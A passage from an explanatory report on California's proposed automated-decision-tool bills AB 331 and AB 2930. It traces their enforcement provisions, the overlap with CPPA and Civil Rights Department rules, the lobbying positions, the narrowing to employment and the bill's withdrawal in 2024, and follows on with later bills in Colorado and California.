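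The June amendments nevertheless made the groups' argument stronger. The flat ban would have made a company liable even for discrimination it overlooked. The later ban would have required a company that found a risk to withdraw its product, but a company that looked less carefully could have kept offering its own. A prosecutor could have challenged a careless assessment, but would first have had to show that it was inadequate, and the bill set no standard for adequacy.

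### Fines, lawsuits and the right to cure

AB 331 would have given companies 60 days to send each completed assessment to the Civil Rights Department (CRD). Fines could have reached $10,000 a day, so a landlord who kept using a tool and filed 30 days late could have owed $300,000.

AB 2930 dropped AB 331's private right to sue. The deadline for handing over an assessment now started when an agency requested it. Companies at first had seven days to answer the CRD and, from June, 30 days to answer the CPPA. The $10,000 daily fine remained but now applied to companies that didn't comply with a request. The attorney general, district attorneys, county counsel, city attorneys, some city prosecutors and, from April, the CRD could sue over any violation. A court could impose a civil penalty of $25,000 per violation only if the violation involved algorithmic discrimination. For a missing notice,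 it could order the company to comply and pay legal costs.

Before asking for such an order, the enforcer had to give the company 45 days' notice. If the company fixed the problem within that time and confirmed the fix under penalty of perjury, the enforcer could no longer seek the order. The associations called this right to cure "illusory" because it did not protect a company from the $25,000 penalty. They also objected that a company would have to promise that no further violations would occur. The official summary of the February draft, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2930* (2024), included this promise, but the operative section required only a statement that the violation had been cured.

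The fifteen groups wanted to abolish the right to cure. They said a similar right in California's consumer privacy law was why the state had brought only one enforcement action in the law's first four years. Their concern was less serious for discrimination, because a company could still be penalized after a cure, but it was well founded for the other duties. A company could have skipped its notices until a prosecutor complained, corrected the violation within 45 days, and paid at most legal costs.

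The agencies might also have lacked the resources to do the work. The CRD told the privacy committee's staff that it didn't have the people or money to hold hearings on fines, and the staff thought it would probably need new administrative law judges. The June amendments moved responsibility for those fines to the CPPA. Its staff said it would need more resources to schedule state agencies' compliance, which the bill allowed to take until 2031. The fifteen groups doubted that public attorneys could handle all the necessary cases and wanted the bill to allow private lawsuits again. The associations wanted the attorney general to be the only enforcer, so that companies would not face different interpretations in different counties.

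A company's potential penalty depended on what counted as one violation. For a hiring tool that unlawfully disfavored 200 women, the penalty would be $25,000 if using the tool was one violation, or $5 million if each woman counted separately. The privacy committee's staff suggested in 2023 that Bauer-Kahan define a violation, but neither bill did, apart from the daily rule for assessments. The associations also feared that prosecutors would multiply every error in an assessment by the number of people affected. That fear was exaggerated, because AB 2930 attached no civil penalty to errors that did not involve discrimination.

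### Did the bills duplicate the agencies' rules?

Business groups complained in both years that the CRD and the CPPA were already writing rules on the same subject. In July 2024 the CPPA's staff agreed that there was "a great deal of overlap" with their draft rules, which also required risk assessments, notice before use and an opt-out. The staff proposed that an equivalent assessment under another law should satisfy the bill. The July text had no such provision, so some companies might have had to assess the same tool twice.

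The two agencies finished their rules in 2025, and the overlap was smaller than the drafts had suggested. The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules took effect on January 1, 2026, according to its page *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. They require businesses to conduct risk assessments and give consumers the right to access information about automated decision-making and to opt out of it. The agency's October *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) defined automated decision-making technology to include technology whose output was a "key factor" in a human's decision. The final definition covers only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making.

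In practice, the CPPA's definition covers decisions made without human involvement, according to the National Law Review. Reviewers count as involved only if they know how to interpret the output and actively weigh it against other relevant information. A company therefore remains subject to the CPPA's rules if its reviewers simply approve the output, although such approval might have been enough to prevent people from opting out under AB 2930. A tool that advises a recruiter who does review the output properly falls outside the CPPA's definition, but AB 2930 would have covered it.

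A business must assess the risks before it uses automated decision-making technology for a significant decision, according to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* (2025). According to Foley's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations*, the first assessments are due by December 31, 2027, and the other duties for automated decision-making start on January 1, 2027.

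The CRD's rules cover only employment and took effect on October 1, 2025. Employers must keep data from automated decision systems for at least four years, and a test or puzzle game that elicits information about a disability may be an unlawful medical inquiry, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). The rules do not require employers to test for bias. But whether an employer tested, and how well, counts as evidence in a discrimination case, according to Fox Rothschild's *Employment Discrimination Using AI Is Still Discrimination* (2025). Orrick's *California's New AI Employment Rules* (2025) concluded that, apart from record-keeping, the rules mostly restate existing law.

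The complaint about duplication was therefore fair for large companies that let software decide alone, since they might have had to conduct assessments and offer opt-outs under both AB 2930 and the CPPA's rules. It was weaker for everyone else. CPPA staff said in 2024 that the agency's rules apply only to businesses that have at least $25 million in annual revenue, hold personal data on 100,000 or more consumers, or get half their revenue from selling or sharing such data. AB 2930 had no such thresholds and also covered government agencies.

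The 40-person firm must now keep its screening data for four years, and it is liable if the tool discriminates unlawfully. But neither agency's rules require it to assess the tool or offer applicants an alternative unless it meets one of the CPPA's thresholds.

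## How AB 2930 was narrowed to employment and dropped in 2024

AB 2930 got much further than AB 331. Bauer-Kahan introduced it on February 15, 2024, and the privacy committee, which she now chaired, passed it 8 to 3 on April 16. The Judiciary Committee passed it 9 to 2 a week later. On May 8 the Assembly Appropriations Committee put it on the suspense file, where AB 331 had ended, but released it on May 16 by a vote of 11 to 4, according to the California Legislature's history of the bill. The full Assembly passed it 50 to 14 on May 21, with nine more votes than it needed. All 14 votes against it came from Republicans.

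The Senate Judiciary Committee passed the bill 9 to 2 on July 2. The Appropriations Committee released it from its suspense file on August 15, by 4 votes to 2, but removed almost every field it covered except employment. The full Senate never voted on the bill.

### Supporters and opponents

Microsoft and Workday, two large companies that sell AI software, supported the first draft. In the April analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Microsoft argued that some organizations would not adopt responsible practices voluntarily. Workday, whose model bill shared the draft's "controlling factor" test, called a "wait and see" approach unworkable and warned that bills that try to solve every AI problem at once tend to "collapse under their own weight".

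Sixteen other organizations, most of them consumer, labor and civil rights groups, said they would support the bill if Bauer-Kahan amended it. They included the California Nurses Association and SEIU California, the state arm of the Service Employees International Union.

The California Chamber of Commerce led the business opposition. It argued that bias exists with or without software and that the technology might one day reduce it. Its coalition also wanted the bill to override local rules and to keep state agencies from regulating ahead of the legislature, but Bauer-Kahan added neither provision.

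The table shows how selected groups appear in three legislative analyses. The last is in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Senate Third Reading Packet* (2024).

| Group | April 16 | July 2 | August 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Workday | Support | Not listed | Not listed |
| Consumer Reports, TechEquity, Greenlining Institute | Support if amended | Support | Support |
| SEIU California | Support if amended | Not listed | Not listed |
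| California Nurses Association | Support if amended | Support if amended | Not listed |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose |
| ACLU California Action | Not listed | Oppose | Oppose |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Oppose | Not listed | Not listed |
| American Staffing Association | Oppose | Not listed | Oppose |
| Google, California Hospital Association | Not listed | Oppose | Oppose |

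A group's absence from a list of opponents does not prove that it changed its mind. The American Staffing Association opposed the bill in April, was missing from the list in July and was back on it in August, and it probably did not drop its objections for those few weeks. The Chamber's absence is equally weak evidence that it had accepted the bill.

Workday said it was moving from "endorse" to "support if amended" because of earlier changes to the bill, according to Pluribus News' *Top tech firm pulls support for Calif. AI bill*. "This is not an outcome we welcome," said Chandler Morse, the vice president whom Bauer-Kahan's office had quoted in support of AB 331. The most likely cause is the bill's switch in April from "controlling factor", the language Workday had been promoting in other states, to "substantial factor".

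The June amendments won over many of the groups that had asked for changes. By July 2, thirteen organizations supported the bill, including Consumer Reports, Legal Aid at Work and one small union, Local 7 of the American Federation of Musicians. The same thirteen were still listed as supporters on August 28.

The larger unions' positions are less clear. The Senate Judiciary Committee reported that in July the nurses still wanted the bill to exclude tools used on people after they are hired. Neither the nurses nor SEIU California appears on the August lists of the bill's supporters and opponents. SEIU probably had not turned against the idea, since it sponsored Bauer-Kahan's next bill on the subject in 2025.

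Two civil liberties groups were among the opponents. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had opposed the bill since April because it was too broad. ACLU California Action, the lobbying arm of the American Civil Liberties Union's California affiliates, opposed it by July, but the Senate analyses don't say why. The group was still listed as an opponent after the Senate removed bail and sentencing from the bill, so if the list was up to date, its objections went beyond criminal justice.

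Most of the other opponents came from three industries. Of the 26 organizations that the Senate Judiciary Committee listed as opposing the bill, eight were from health care, six from banking and lending, and six from insurance. They included Kaiser Permanente, the California Medical Association and the California Bankers Association. All three industries had asked for exemptions.

### The August amendments

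The August 15 amendments gave all three industries most of what they wanted. The California Legislature's text from that date strikes out education, housing, utilities, health care, financial services, criminal justice, voting and every other listed field except employment. A hospital or bank would still have had duties as an employer, but not when it used software to choose patients or borrowers.

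A second round of amendments on August 28 rewrote the definition of an ADT. The final text on AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, also gives government a much smaller role, both as a user of ADTs and as an enforcer.

| | July 3 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Employment decisions covered | Pay, promotion, hiring, termination and some automated task allocation | The same |
| Other listed fields | Twelve | None |
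| Deployers | Private parties and government agencies | Private parties only |
| Who could sue | The attorney general, local public attorneys and the CRD | The CRD |
| Fine for withholding an assessment | Up to $10,000 a day, through the CPPA | None |
| Civil penalty for discrimination | $25,000 per violation | The same |

The narrowed bill kept the assessments, notices, explanations and opt-out for employment decisions. An employer that ranked résumés with software would have had much the same duties as before, and a program that gave low-rated workers fewer shifts would still have been covered. The bill would no longer have covered the hospital algorithm, which was the best evidence for regulating ADTs, or a credit score used for a home loan.

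The narrowed bill covered little besides employment, though news reports described it as covering only employment. Its definition of a consequential decision still included access to government benefits and services and penalties imposed by the government. Since government agencies no longer counted as deployers, this clause could have applied only to private parties, such as a company that decided on a county's behalf who received a public benefit.

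The bill became broader in one respect. From June, an ADT had to be an AI system, but the August 28 definition also included tools based on "statistical modeling" or "data analytics". This definition followed wording from a 2023 California law on inventorying the state's own high-risk systems. It excluded calculators, databases, spam filters and some other common software, but did not mention spreadsheets. A spreadsheet that scored job applicants using a formula an analyst had worked out with ordinary statistics would probably have counted as an ADT, even without any AI.

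The enforcement changes did not fully satisfy either side. Businesses had asked for the attorney general to be the single enforcer, but the bill gave that job to the CRD, a civil rights agency. In July, Mahoney had recommended that the CPPA support the bill if the agency gained power to enforce it and write rules under it, but the final text gave the CPPA no role. The CRD could still demand an assessment within 30 days, but if a company refused, the department's only remedy was to sue for a court order.

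The Senate Appropriations Committee called the CRD's costs "unknown, potentially significant", because the department would need investigators, lawyers and outside experts to handle complaints about an unknown number of ADTs. AB 331 would have required companies to file every assessment. AB 2930 dropped that requirement, but it left only the CRD able to sue, so enforcement would have depended on the department's budget.

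### Why employment was the field that remained

Employment survived even though the unions had asked Bauer-Kahan to take much of it out. In April, SEIU California and its allies wanted the bill to cover hiring but not the management of existing employees. Their reasons included employers' power over workers and the many other laws that apply at work. The August text instead kept pay, promotion, termination and task allocation, and dropped the consumer protections that these groups had wanted to strengthen.

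The final text did state that the bill would not reduce workers' rights under other laws or under a collective bargaining agreement. But the bill no longer matched its supporters' argument for it. Their July letter had given four specific examples of harmful or risky uses, none of which was an employment decision: predicting whether defendants would reoffend, separating children from their parents, deciding who gets unemployment insurance, and allocating affordable housing.

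Neither the official history nor the floor analysis explains why the committee limited the bill to employment. Cost is one possible reason, since fewer fields meant fewer tools and fewer complaints for the CRD to investigate. But cost does not explain why the committee chose employment over, say, housing. Nor does the CRD's experience with job discrimination cases, because the department also enforces the state's housing discrimination law.

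Lobbying explains more of the narrowing. Twenty of the 26 listed opponents belonged to industries that the amendments largely exempted, and the July list contained no association formed to represent employers in hiring. Lobbying does not explain why housing was removed, since the list included no landlord group. The committee may have found it simpler to keep one field than to argue over each of the others.

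If the bill was narrowed to reduce opposition, there is no sign in the lists of opponents that this worked. The number of listed opponents rose from 26 in July to 31 on August 28. The additions included two staffing associations, which had an obvious interest in a hiring bill. Nearly all the health, banking and insurance groups were still listed. Some may have objected as employers, but the list may also have been partly out of date. The same analysis still included a statement by Bauer-Kahan about bias in housing and sentencing, which the bill no longer covered.

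### The last night of the session

The late amendments left almost no time for a vote. On August 28 the Senate voted 31 to 9 to suspend a rule on legislative deadlines, and it amended the bill the same day. That vote was procedural, not a count of the bill's supporters. The state constitution normally requires a bill to be available in its final form for 72 hours before lawmakers can pass it, so the earliest possible vote was on August 31, the last day of the session. If the Senate had passed the bill, the Assembly would have had to approve the Senate's changes that night.

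Neither vote took place. Senator Thomas Umberg had the bill moved to the inactive file about 15 minutes before the legislature adjourned, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024). Umberg, a Democrat, had voted for the bill as chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Assembly members need a senator to handle their bills on the Senate floor, so his request is not evidence that he opposed it.

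Bauer-Kahan told Pluribus News that holding the bill was her own decision. "While we had the votes for passage, getting the policy right is priority one," she said. She promised a stronger bill the next year, covering "all necessary spaces" with strong enforcement. CalMatters (2024) also reported that she withdrew the bill after the Senate Appropriations Committee narrowed it.

Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, gave a different account in *Landmark AI Discrimination Bill Stalls Out in California Legislature* (2024). The firm wrote that the bill had been "poised for passage" but that lawmakers could not agree on a final version in time.

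Bauer-Kahan's explanation is plausible. The final text lacked most of the fields and enforcers she had wanted, and passing it might have made it harder to persuade lawmakers to return to the subject a year later. But the committee cut the bill on August 15, and work on the narrow version continued for almost two more weeks. If losing the other fields was reason enough to drop the bill, it is unclear why anyone rewrote the definition of an automated decision tool on August 28.

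The law firm's account fits that timing better, though the firm did not name the lawmakers who disagreed or say what they disagreed about. Amending the bill again after August 28 would have made it miss the deadline, so a dispute on the last night could only have been about whether to pass the existing text.

Her claim that she had the votes cannot be checked. The Assembly had passed a much broader version with 50 votes, which suggests that it could have passed a narrower one, and Democrats held a large majority in the Senate. But 15 minutes before adjournment, there was hardly time for two floor votes. The two accounts are also compatible, since she could have had enough votes for a bill she no longer thought worth passing, especially if negotiations to improve it had failed.

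### Colorado, AB 1018 and SB 947

Colorado's governor signed a law like the one Bauer-Kahan wanted on May 17, 2024, four days before the Assembly voted on AB 2930. The law requires developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. The Senate Judiciary Committee called it the first comprehensive state law on the subject, and Bloomberg Law reported that Bauer-Kahan's earlier attempts had helped inspire it. In 2025, Colorado's legislature postponed the date the law would take effect.

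In 2025, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1018, which again covered fields such as employment, finance and housing. SEIU California, which had offered only conditional support in 2024, co-sponsored the bill with TechEquity Action, according to the California Legislature's *Automated decision systems* (2025). The Assembly passed it 50 to 16 on June 2. AB 1018 would also have let people appeal automated decisions, whereas AB 2930 had offered only an explanation and a chance to correct wrong data.

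The bill then stalled at the same stage as AB 2930. Amendments on September 5 excluded generative AI systems, added other exemptions and shortened how long companies had to keep documents. A week later, on the eve of adjournment, Bauer-Kahan held the bill. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) attributed the delay partly to the technology industry's concerns. Local News Matters reported that Bauer-Kahan made it a two-year bill, which allowed it to return in 2026 and left time for talks with Governor Gavin Newsom and more than 70 opponents.

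Unions meanwhile pursued the separate workplace rules they had called for in 2024. Newsom vetoed the first attempt, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 7, in 2025. McNerney tried again with SB 947, which the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Employment* (2026). Lawmakers passed the bill at the end of their 2026 session.

SB 947 is much narrower than AB 2930 was even after the August cuts. It would bar employers from firing or disciplining a worker based solely on an AI system's output, according to the California Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026). If the system was the main evaluator, a human would have to review and corroborate the decision. Workers would have the right to know that an employer used AI to discipline or fire them, and they could request the data behind the decision. These rules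 would apply whether or not the decision was discriminatory, but they would not protect job applicants, such as those rejected by a résumé screener.
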